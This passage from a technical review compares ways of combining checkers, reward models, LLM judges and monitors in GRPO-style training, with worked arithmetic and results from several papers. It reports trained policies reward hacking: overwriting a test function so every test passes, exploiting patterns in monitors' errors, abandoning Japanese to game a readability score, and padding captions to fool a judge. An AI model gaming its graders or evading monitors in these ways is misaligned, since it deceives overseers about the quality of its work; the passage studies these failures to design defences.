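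$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the checker rejects the answer,} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s & \text{if the checker accepts it.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so an answer that fools only the reward model can never outscore one that the checker accepts. The checker is a fixed program that compares the final answer with a reference, so HERO combines a learned scorer with a rule, not an LLM judge. An LLM judge in its place would sometimes accept an exploit and put it in the higher range.

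HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, on the assumption that they are more informative. With $\sigma_u$ as the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ as its running average, the weight is

$$W = W_{\min} + \frac{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}.$$

The paper's main text sets the limits at 0.5 and 2 with $k = 5$, but its appendix gives 0.4 and 3 with $k = 6$. The paper multiplies the reward by this weight, which is the same for every answer in a group, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", so the training code may apply the weight after that division.

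Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 2,000 problems that the checker handles well. The first column averages four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the second shows scores on HardVerify-Math, where GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Reward | Easily checked | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, checker weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
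| Weighted sum, checker weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, checker weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums did little or no better than the checker alone, while HERO clearly improved on it. Most of the gain came from ranking the rejected answers. When Tao and colleagues ranked only those and gave every accepted answer the same reward, the HardVerify-Math score rose from 62.2 to 68.4. A plain gate discards the information that some rejected answers are partly or even fully correct.

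The same feature makes exploits possible. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, the reward model alone ranks them, and GRPO's normalisation can turn rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 into full-sized advantages. This matters most on problems that the checker handles badly. In a run on such problems that used only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% to almost zero.

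HERO's advantage was also smaller when Tao and colleagues trained on those problems. It scored 56.8 on the easily checked benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for the reward model alone. That comparison can't show whether HERO prevents the collapse, because the reward-model policy scored 79.6 on MATH500 and so probably comes from a checkpoint saved before any collapse.

### A judge's score as a multiplier

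Multiplication can also give a judge limited influence over a reward that something more reliable has already determined. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, used this design to train a guardrail, a model that checks users' messages against a company's written rules. For each rule, the model decides whether the message violates it and may first write out its reasoning. Labels determine whether the verdict is right. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, then rates the reasoning with a score $Q$ from 1 to 5, and the reward for a correct verdict is multiplied by

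$$m(Q) = 1 + \frac{Q - 3}{4},$$

which runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Flattering the judge can therefore triple the reward for a correct verdict but can't make a wrong verdict pay.

Multiplying a negative reward by 1.5 for good reasoning would increase the penalty, so Kazemi Rad and colleagues multiply the reward for wrong verdicts by $2 - m(Q)$ instead, with a minimum of 1. Without that minimum, a high rating from the judge could reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict from 1.25 to 0.625. With it, the penalty stays at 1.25 for well-reasoned wrong verdicts and rises to 1.875 for poorly reasoned ones.

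A second limit applies when reasoning wasn't needed. During training, the system also samples a verdict without reasoning, and if both verdicts are right, it caps the multiplier at 1. Without this cap, well-written but unnecessary reasoning could earn 1.5, while correctly skipping it would earn only 1.0.

In one comparison, adding the judge raised the F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms) from 78.1 to 80.0. It also raised the share of rules on which the model wrote out its reasoning from 25% to 37%, so part of the gain may come from more frequent reasoning. The experiments tested removing the judge but not removing only the two limits, so the argument for the limits is based on arithmetic. Verdicts were checked against labels, so the result doesn't apply directly to a task where a classifier would have to replace the labels.

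### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

The most direct comparison of penalties with exclusion comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark published on LessWrong. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A grading flaw let the policy replace the function that ran the tests with one that always passed. After training without countermeasures, the policy did so in about 79% of its answers.

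The benchmark added a monitor, an extra grader that only looks for cheating, and tested two ways of handling a flagged answer. One subtracted 3.0 from the reward, the same amount given for a correct solution. The other, screening, is the exclusion rule from the first table. The monitors included a perfect one that could see the real tests, the same monitor with random errors added, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations) and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination had three runs.

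With the perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. With the probe, no penalty run learned to cheat, but one of the three screening runs did. With the judge, two of the three screening runs learned to cheat, while the penalty gave some protection. Across all monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

The difference arises because GRPO can give a penalised answer a negative advantage, whereas an excluded answer has no effect. Exclusion also shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor came to flag more than half of the answers, and the few exploits it missed then dominated each update. But penalties do more damage when the monitor is wrong, because they push the policy away from good answers. At equal monitor accuracy, exclusion left the policy 2.3 percentage points better at programming than penalties did. The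 judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but was right about only half of all answers during training, and the policy learned noticeably less whether flagged answers were penalised or excluded.

One failed run shows how large a penalty has to be. An exploit that escaped the monitor earned 3.5 (3.0 for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting), and an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. If the monitor catches a share $p$ of the exploits and subtracts $\lambda$ each time, an exploit earns $3.5 - p\lambda$ on average. With $\lambda = 3$, an exploit earns more on average than an honest wrong answer unless the monitor catches every exploit. The monitor in this run caught 90%, so exploits averaged 0.8 and spread. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more severely.

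Exploits also compete with correct answers. In their follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) calculate that when the policy solved 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25 after allowing for false flags, well above the exploit's 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the exploit would earn more than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

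The follow-up used ten runs per condition, 400 training steps instead of 200, and different monitors. This time, most runs learned to cheat despite a penalty, both with Qwen3 235B as the judge and with a probe trained on data from other tasks. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with errors placed at random, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Policies had learned to exploit patterns in the real monitors' errors, which random errors lack. The probe in the first benchmark may have done better because its training data came from the same kind of programming problem. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own environment, it suppressed the behaviour much more effectively.

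## Setting the weights when rewards are normalised within a group

Under GRPO, adding the classifier's and the judge's scores with weights of 0.5 each usually doesn't give them equal influence on training. An update depends on how far each answer's reward lies from the group mean, so a grader that gives all the answers in a group nearly the same score has little influence, whatever its weight.

A short formula gives the actual influence. Let $w_k$ be the weight of reward $k$, $s_k$ the standard deviation of its scores in the group, and $z_{k,i}$ answer $i$'s score after subtracting the group mean and dividing by $s_k$. If $s_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, the advantage is

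$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k s_k}{s_{\text{total}}}\, z_{k,i}.$$

The normalised scores $z$ all have the same spread, so the fraction multiplying each one is that reward's effective weight. With two graders, the ratio of their effective weights is $w_1 s_1$ to $w_2 s_2$. Dr. GRPO removes $s_{\text{total}}$ but leaves this ratio unchanged.

### A group of four answers

In the following invented group, the first answer is an exploit that the classifier overrates, and the second is the best honest answer. Each grader has a weight of 0.5.

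| Answer | Classifier | Judge | Advantage if scores are added first | Advantage if each score is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploit) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.16 |
| 2 (best honest answer) | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.34 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.29 |

The standard deviation is 0.35 for the classifier's scores and 0.07 for the judge's, so the classifier has 4.9 times the judge's influence. When GRPO adds the scores before normalising, the exploit gets by far the highest advantage, although the judge ranked it last. Across the group, the advantages correlate at 0.99 with the classifier's scores and −0.73 with the judge's, so the update works against the judge's ranking.

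Lowering the classifier's weight would correct this. The second answer ranks above the exploit when the weight is below 0.2, and the two graders have equal influence at 0.17. These values apply only to this group, since the scores for the next prompt may have a different spread and would then need different weights.

Decoupled normalisation solves the problem of scale by normalising each reward within the group before adding:

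$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}.$$

The effective weights now match the nominal ones, and the honest second answer has the highest advantage. But the exploit's advantage is still positive, at 0.16, so the update makes the exploit slightly more likely. Its advantage turns negative only when the classifier's weight is below 0.45, and above 0.55 the exploit has the highest advantage again. Decoupling gives each grader the influence the developer chose, whether or not that grader is right.

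It also makes updates smaller when the graders disagree. With equal weights that add up to 1, the standard deviation of the advantages is $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two graders' scores in the group. Here $r$ is −0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.30, whereas GRPO's usual normalisation always makes it 1. This gives more weight to groups on which the graders agree, which is useful if agreement is a sign of quality, but it also gives the strongest reinforcement to exploits that both graders overrate.

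### Small differences become large ones

Now suppose the first answer really is the best, with the same classifier scores, and the judge finds all four equally good. Random variation makes the judge's scores 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60. If GRPO adds the scores before normalising, this noise hardly matters, and the first answer has an advantage of 1.73 while the second has −0.56. With decoupled normalisation, both have an advantage of 0.58, because the judge's random difference of 0.01 cancels the classifier's difference of 0.8.

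The cause is division by a very small standard deviation, which also turns noise into full-sized advantages when a judge is the only grader. If the answers don't differ in quality, any differences in the judge's scores are noise, and decoupling gives this noise the judge's full weight.

One safeguard is a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.05, the second answer's normalised judge score falls from 1.73 to 0.15, and the first answer leads again, 0.84 to −0.21. The scores in the table would not change, because the judge's standard deviation there is above 0.05. A developer can set the minimum by having the judge score the same answers several times and measuring how much the scores vary.

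### MO-GRPO and the readability exploit

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposes decoupled normalisation as a defence against reward hacking. It proves that in very large groups with uncorrelated rewards, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of $s_k/s_{\text{total}}$ with reward $k$, so a reward that varies more has more influence. With decoupled normalisation, the correlation with each of $K$ rewards is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 when there are two. Rescaling a reward, for example from 0–1 to 0–100, then has no effect.

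The first test of MO-GRPO used a small network instead of a language model. The network chose among 50 actions, each with a hidden value, and received three noisy readings of that value as rewards. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, even though these were more precise than the first. MO-GRPO improved all three. Most of the spread in the first reward was noise, so the test shows that a reward's influence under GRPO depends on its spread, not on how informative it is.

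The main experiments trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with a reference translation. The other was jReadability, an automatic score for how easy a Japanese text is to read. In the training run that Ichihara and colleagues plotted, jReadability's standard deviation was consistently larger than BLEURT's. GPT-4o-mini was the reference grader and compared each trained policy's translations with the untrained model's. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won.

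| Policy | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | BLEURT | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | jReadability | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| | Win rate | 50.0 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Sarashina 3B | BLEURT | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | jReadability | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Win rate | 50.0 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | BLEURT | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
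| | jReadability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Win rate | 50.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |

The Llama policy trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified version of the English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. BLEURT scored the exploit lower than a real translation, but its scores varied too little to outweigh the gain in readability.

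MO-GRPO had the highest win rate for all three policies, but the Qwen result is hard to interpret because the win rate reached 88.8% while both rewards stayed within 0.01 of their starting values. GPT-4o-mini evidently responded to something that neither reward measured, so a better balance between the rewards can't fully explain this gain.

Translation into Chinese gave a similar result. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised that share to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues also tried changing the readability reward to penalise text in the wrong language. With ordinary GRPO, this reduced the share to 1.2% and raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with the same penalty. Correcting the flawed reward worked almost as well as rebalancing the rewards, but unlike rebalancing,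 it requires a developer to discover the exploit first.

The experiment closest to a classifier reward combined a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which tends to favour long answers, with a score for staying close to the length of a reference answer. For Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to its starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict. But a policy that barely changes has learned little, and they did not use a reference grader here to check whether its answers had improved.

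They also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured in advance on older translation data. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led to reward hacking, and MO-GRPO's results were only slightly better. Giving the rewards comparable scales may therefore matter more than recalculating the scale for every group. A fixed scale could help a developer with a noisy judge, because it doesn't magnify differences of 0.01. But the measured standard deviation has to suit the training prompts, and Ichihara and colleagues report unstable learning when the statistics differ between domains.

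Their method gives all rewards the same weight after normalising. They warn that this can be a problem when some goals matter more than others or some reward models are less reliable. They suggest adding weights but do not test any.

### GDPO and rewards of unequal difficulty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same normalisation but give a different reason for it. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. If the second answer passes one, GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −1 and +1. If it passes both, the advantages are still −1 and +1. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so meeting both criteria produces a stronger update. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it divides by one less than the number of answers when computing the variance.)

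Decoupling doesn't preserve every such difference. The paper claims that decoupling gives non-zero advantages when three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. But the normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel at equal weights, as they do in GRPO. The argument for decoupling also doesn't hold if the developer simply wants the highest total, because two answers with the same total should then have the same advantage. It is therefore stronger when the rewards have arbitrary scales, as those from a classifier and a judge usually do.

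Unlike MO-GRPO, GDPO applies the developer's weights to the normalised scores and then normalises the result across the whole training batch. Each group's advantages sum to zero, so the second step only divides them all by the same number. This keeps updates a similar size when a developer adds more rewards, and some runs without it failed to learn.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and the other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if it didn't. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, while GDPO averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues removed only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, as in Dr. GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% but the format was never correct, possibly because the correctness reward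 has a range six times as wide. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, the division scales their differences in format to a standard deviation of 1. Without it, these differences produce small updates compared with those from other prompts.

The second experiment shows the limits of weights more clearly. Three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In the 1.5B model's runs, it was close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness at first declined. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately.

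Liu and colleagues then kept the weight for correctness at 1 and reduced the weight for length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method. It rose clearly only at 0.25. This is probably because the weight determines which answer scores higher only when the two rewards favour different answers in the same group. In a group of four wrong answers, the correctness reward is the same for all of them, so any positive weight on length favours the short ones.

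Giving the length reward only to correct answers (a gate) was more effective than reducing its weight. With the gate, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose to 53.3% under GRPO and 57.7% under GDPO, both above its starting level. But more answers went over the length limit, rising from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers. A developer may therefore have to choose how to combine the rewards before tuning their weights.

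These experiments used only rule-based rewards, so a policy could not increase its reward by flattering a judge or exploiting a classifier's errors. The experiments show that decoupling can balance accurate rewards, but not how it behaves when a reward is wrong.

### Decoupling with an LLM judge

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested decoupled normalisation with rewards from an LLM judge in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to describe images and used GPT-4o-mini to give each caption three scores: the share of its claims that were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and the quality of its language. The judge counted a claim as correct only if it described something a person could point to in the image. The language score also fell to 0 when a caption was much shorter or longer than the reference.

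The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with equal reward weights. DCScore measures correctness and completeness. CaptionQA tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions with those of other models.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
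| Scores added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Scores normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Normalised separately, no pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Normalised separately, no language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Adding the scores before normalising them left the policy worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks, while normalising them separately improved it on all three. The difference is far larger than in the GDPO experiments. The result suggests that the method can work with a judge's graded scores despite their noise, although the table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

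Decoupling did not protect the policy from a flaw in the judge's instructions. Without the rule about pointing, the policy learned to fill its captions with fluent remarks about harmony and tranquillity, which the judge accepted as correct claims. On CaptionQA and CapArena, the result was worse than when the scores were added before normalisation. All three scores came from the same judge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge and a separately trained classifier disagree.

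### When the judge gives every answer the same score

When a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, as in the refund example, its scores don't help rank the answers, and decoupled normalisation can't change that.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge that came close to this. In its method, TraceLift, the policy writes a plan for a program and a frozen model writes the program from that plan. Half the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the plan multiplied by the plan's "uplift", which is how much more often the frozen model succeeds with the plan than without it.

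In one version, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which assigned the quality score using a written rubric. Of 600 scores logged during training, 573 were exactly 1.0 and the mean was 0.990. If the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only 1.0s. In another, the quality score came from a reward model trained to rank a good plan above flawed plans for the same problem. The average success rate on four programming benchmarks was 51.5% with the judge, 54.9% with the trained reward model, and 52.3% with the test result as the only reward.

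The judge made so little difference because of the reward formula. With a quality score of 1, the second half of the reward is the success rate with the plan minus the success rate without it. The rate without the plan is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The remaining term, the success rate with the plan, measures whether the program works, which the first half of the reward already measures. Han and colleagues also suggest that small groups amplify noise in the judge's scores, but they did not measure this.

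Here the trained scorer gave a better ranking, though both versions used similar rubrics. A developer can check for this problem before training by having the judge score several groups of answers from the starting policy and counting the groups in which every answer gets the same score. If most do, a larger weight won't help, but stricter criteria or a finer scale might. Decoupling would also be risky with such a judge. In a group of eight with seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9, the lower-scored answer would have a normalised judge score of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

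### Choosing the weights

Developers should not choose weights by comparing the training rewards of different runs, because changing the weights changes how the reward is calculated. Suppose a run with a classifier weight of 0.9 ends in an exploit that scores 1.0 on the classifier and 0.1 on the judge, while a run with a weight of 0.5 produces honest answers that score 0.6 and 0.8. The average training reward is 0.91 in the first run and 0.70 in the second, so choosing the run with the higher reward would select the exploit. Scoring both runs with the same weights removes the difference in scale, but the result still depends on the two graders that the policy was trained to satisfy.

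The comparison therefore needs a reference grader. A developer can first have the classifier and the judge score groups of answers from the starting policy, then calculate $w_k s_k$ for each to see how the nominal weights will act. The developer can then do short training runs with several weights and have the reference grader score each resulting policy on prompts not used in training. Including weights of 0 and 1 shows whether the combination is better than the classifier or the judge alone.

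Ye and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind, varying the weight for correctness while keeping the weights for coverage and language at 0.3.

| Benchmark | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 41.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| CapArena | −13.8 | −3.8 | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |

Leaving the reward out clearly hurt results, but the best of the other four weights was different on each benchmark. A sweep can't determine how much a developer should value correctness relative to overall appeal. Ye and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for their main results and reported them on the same three benchmarks, so those results are probably slightly too favourable. Using a separate set of prompts for the final evaluation would avoid this.

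None of these four papers compares training with a classifier alone, a judge alone and several weighted sums of the two on the same task. TraceLift comes closest, but it pairs test results with either a trained scorer or a judge and never combines the scorer with the judge. These papers therefore give developers no measured ratio of classifier to judge to start from.

The weights can change during training, but fixed weights are the simplest, and the three papers on decoupled normalisation all use them. If GRPO adds the scores before normalising, though, the effective weights change even when the nominal ones are fixed. When a pass-fail classifier accepts four of eight answers, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. As the policy learns to satisfy the classifier, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 at seven of eight, and at eight of eight the classifier has no influence. Decoupling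 prevents the gradual decline, but it also makes a single rejected answer in eight count heavily.

A schedule changes the weights at planned points. For example, training could begin with the judge alone and add the politeness classifier once the policy answers most questions. This might have prevented the early fall in correctness in the GDPO experiment, where the policy learned to be brief first. However, a developer has to choose the timing before knowing how quickly the policy will learn. A gate has a similar effect and doesn't require the developer to set the timing.

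Constraint-based methods adjust a weight according to the policy's results. The developer sets a target $\tau$ for the average classifier score $\bar c$ and trains on the reward $j + \lambda c$, where $j$ is the judge's score. After each step, the weight changes to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\tau - \bar c)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the average is below the target and falls once it is above it. This suits a classifier that is reliable up to a moderate score but easy to exploit near its maximum, since the policy soon gains nothing from pushing the score higher. But if an exploit is the easiest way to reach the target, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the exploit pays. The Lagrangian method that failed in *Multi-Reward Hacking* adjusts its weight on this principle.

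## Calling the judge on only some outputs

A judge that grades each answer separately needs one call per answer, so the number of calls per training step is the number of prompts times the group size. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with 64 prompts per step and 32 answers per prompt, which required 2,048 calls. They report that judge calls dominated the running time, even with 32 workers sending them in parallel. To limit the computation, they used a 120-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics once, before training, and a 20-billion-parameter model to grade answers at every step.

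Comparing answers in pairs requires many more judge calls. A group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so a group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight gradings. With groups of 32, the size Bhattarai and colleagues used, each prompt would need 496 comparisons and each step 31,744.

Grading a whole group in one call would reduce 2,048 judge calls to 64, although each call would contain 32 answers. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that offers this option. In this mode, AgentTune's judge has to rank the answers strictly, so even equally good answers get different scores, and GRPO's normalisation turns these differences into full-sized advantages.

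A developer can also make fewer judge calls by sending the judge only some outputs and using the classifier to score the rest. This is called routing, and its value depends on whether the router sends the judge the outputs the classifier gets wrong.

### A router based on the classifier's uncertainty

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Its classifier compares two answers to the same prompt, because uncertainty is easier to define for a pair than for a single score. Human preferences only show which of two answers people like better. Adding 5 to a reward model's scores for all the answers to a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so two equally good models can give the same answer very different scores. Disagreement between models is a common measure of uncertainty, but here it may not indicate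 any. The difference between two answers' scores doesn't have this problem.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 answer pairs to predict which answer people preferred. They presented each pair in both orders so that the classifier would not learn to favour a position.

A classifier's score for a reply can be uncertain because people disagree about similar replies or because the training data contains nothing like it. In the refund example, the politeness classifier might give a blunt reply 0.5 because the staff disagreed about blunt replies. It might give 0.97 to a reply in a style that appears nowhere in its training data. Sending the judge only replies that score near 0.5 would include the blunt reply and miss the unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge adds little where people disagree, so their router decides when to call the judge based only on unfamiliarity.

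They measure it with a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which needs only one pass through one model. The classifier first computes a raw difference $g$ between the two answers. It then computes the uncertainty $u$ and the final difference $p$:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}.$$

The vector $\phi$ is the classifier's internal representation of the pair. The matrix $\Sigma$ is computed from the training pairs and makes the product large when few of them resemble the new pair. The constant $\lambda$ is set to 10. For a pair that resembles many training pairs, $u$ is close to 1. If $g$ is 2, the classifier estimates an 88% chance that people would prefer the first answer when $u = 1$, and an 81% chance when $u = 1.4$. The uncertainty estimate hardly affected the classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 79.3%,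 compared with 80.1% for an ordinary pairwise classifier.

If $u$ is at or below a threshold, the system uses $p$. Otherwise, it asks DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, which answer is better. The judge can choose either answer or declare a tie, and the system converts the verdict to a difference of 2, −2 or 0.

The differences $d_{ij}$ from both sources then go into one formula. With $K$ answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is its average lead over the others:

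$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d_{ij}.$$

Suppose the classifier prefers an answer to its three rivals by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its advantage is the average, 0.6. If the third pair is unfamiliar and the judge prefers the rival, −2 replaces 0.3 and the advantage falls to −0.17. So one call to the judge can reverse the direction of the update for that answer.

This formula is from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a close relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues note that GRPO could use the same differences, but they trained only with RLOO. The division could matter when only the classifier scores a group and its scores are nearly equal, because RLOO would make a small update and GRPO would make a full-sized one.

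### What routing gains on fixed pairs

Xu and colleagues first tested the router without training a policy, using the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. They varied the threshold and compared the router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Pairs judged | Accuracy, uncertain pairs judged | Accuracy, random pairs judged | Time, uncertain | Time, random |
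|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Judging 42.5% of the pairs achieved 86% of the improvement from judging them all, in 55% of the time. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the saving in time was slightly smaller than the saving in calls. But the router also did better than random selection in the same amount of time, reaching 90.6% in about 540 seconds compared with 89.1%.

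On ordinary chat, the router scored 98.3%, higher than the classifier alone (95.8%) or the judge alone (95.5%). This suggests that the classifier was the better grader on pairs where its uncertainty was low. On safety questions, uncertainty was evidently a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes. With the judge called on 42.5% of all pairs, the router scored 90.0% on these questions, while choosing pairs for the judge at random scored 91.6%.

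RM-Bench, a harder test with 11,943 comparisons, uses differences in style to mislead the grader. Sending 44.1% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random selection and 88.1% for the judge alone. On the hardest comparisons, the classifier was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The router raised this to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone. The remaining gap comes entirely from pairs the router left to the classifier, so attractive style often misled the classifier without making it uncertain.

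### What routing gains in training

The policy in the training runs was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote four answers to each of 19,456 prompts, which gives six pairs per prompt and 1,536 per batch of 256 prompts. The judge's host accepted 200 requests a minute. At that rate, judging every pair would have taken almost eight minutes per batch and 9.7 hours for the run. The router sent the judge between about 92 and 276 pairs per batch, depending on the threshold, so judging them took less than a minute and a half per batch.

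The table shows the policies' results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Each score is the percentage of comparisons the policy won against an older GPT-4 model, according to an LLM judge. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Training | Pairs judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5 | 22.31 |
| Classifier only | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 |
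| | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| Random pairs judged | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 |

The classifier alone produced most of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, it added 3.6 points to the untrained model's score, and the judge added at most another 1.7. The confidence intervals for the classifier alone (26.2 to 29.7) and the best routed policy (27.6 to 31.7) overlap. Selecting uncertain pairs beat random selection at every threshold on both benchmarks, and at two of the three thresholds on a third, MT-Bench. The evidence that this selection helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

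Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge on every pair, so it is unknown how much of the judge's possible benefit the router captured. At two of the three thresholds, choosing the judge's pairs at random gave a lower Arena-Hard score than using the classifier alone. This could be chance, or the judge's coarse verdicts of 2, 0 and −2 may have replaced the classifier's useful finer distinctions on familiar pairs.

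The router also sent far fewer pairs to the judge in training than on the benchmarks. At a threshold of 1.30, it sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs but only 9.0% of the policy's pairs. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark to predict how often the router will call the judge at a given threshold, and should measure $u$ on answers from the starting policy instead.

Even that measurement may go out of date as the policy changes during training. If the policy's answers become less familiar to the classifier, a fixed threshold sends more of them to the judge, which raises the cost. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to keep the number of calls within the host's limit. But raising it would leave more of the unfamiliar answers to the classifier, whose scores are least reliable on them.

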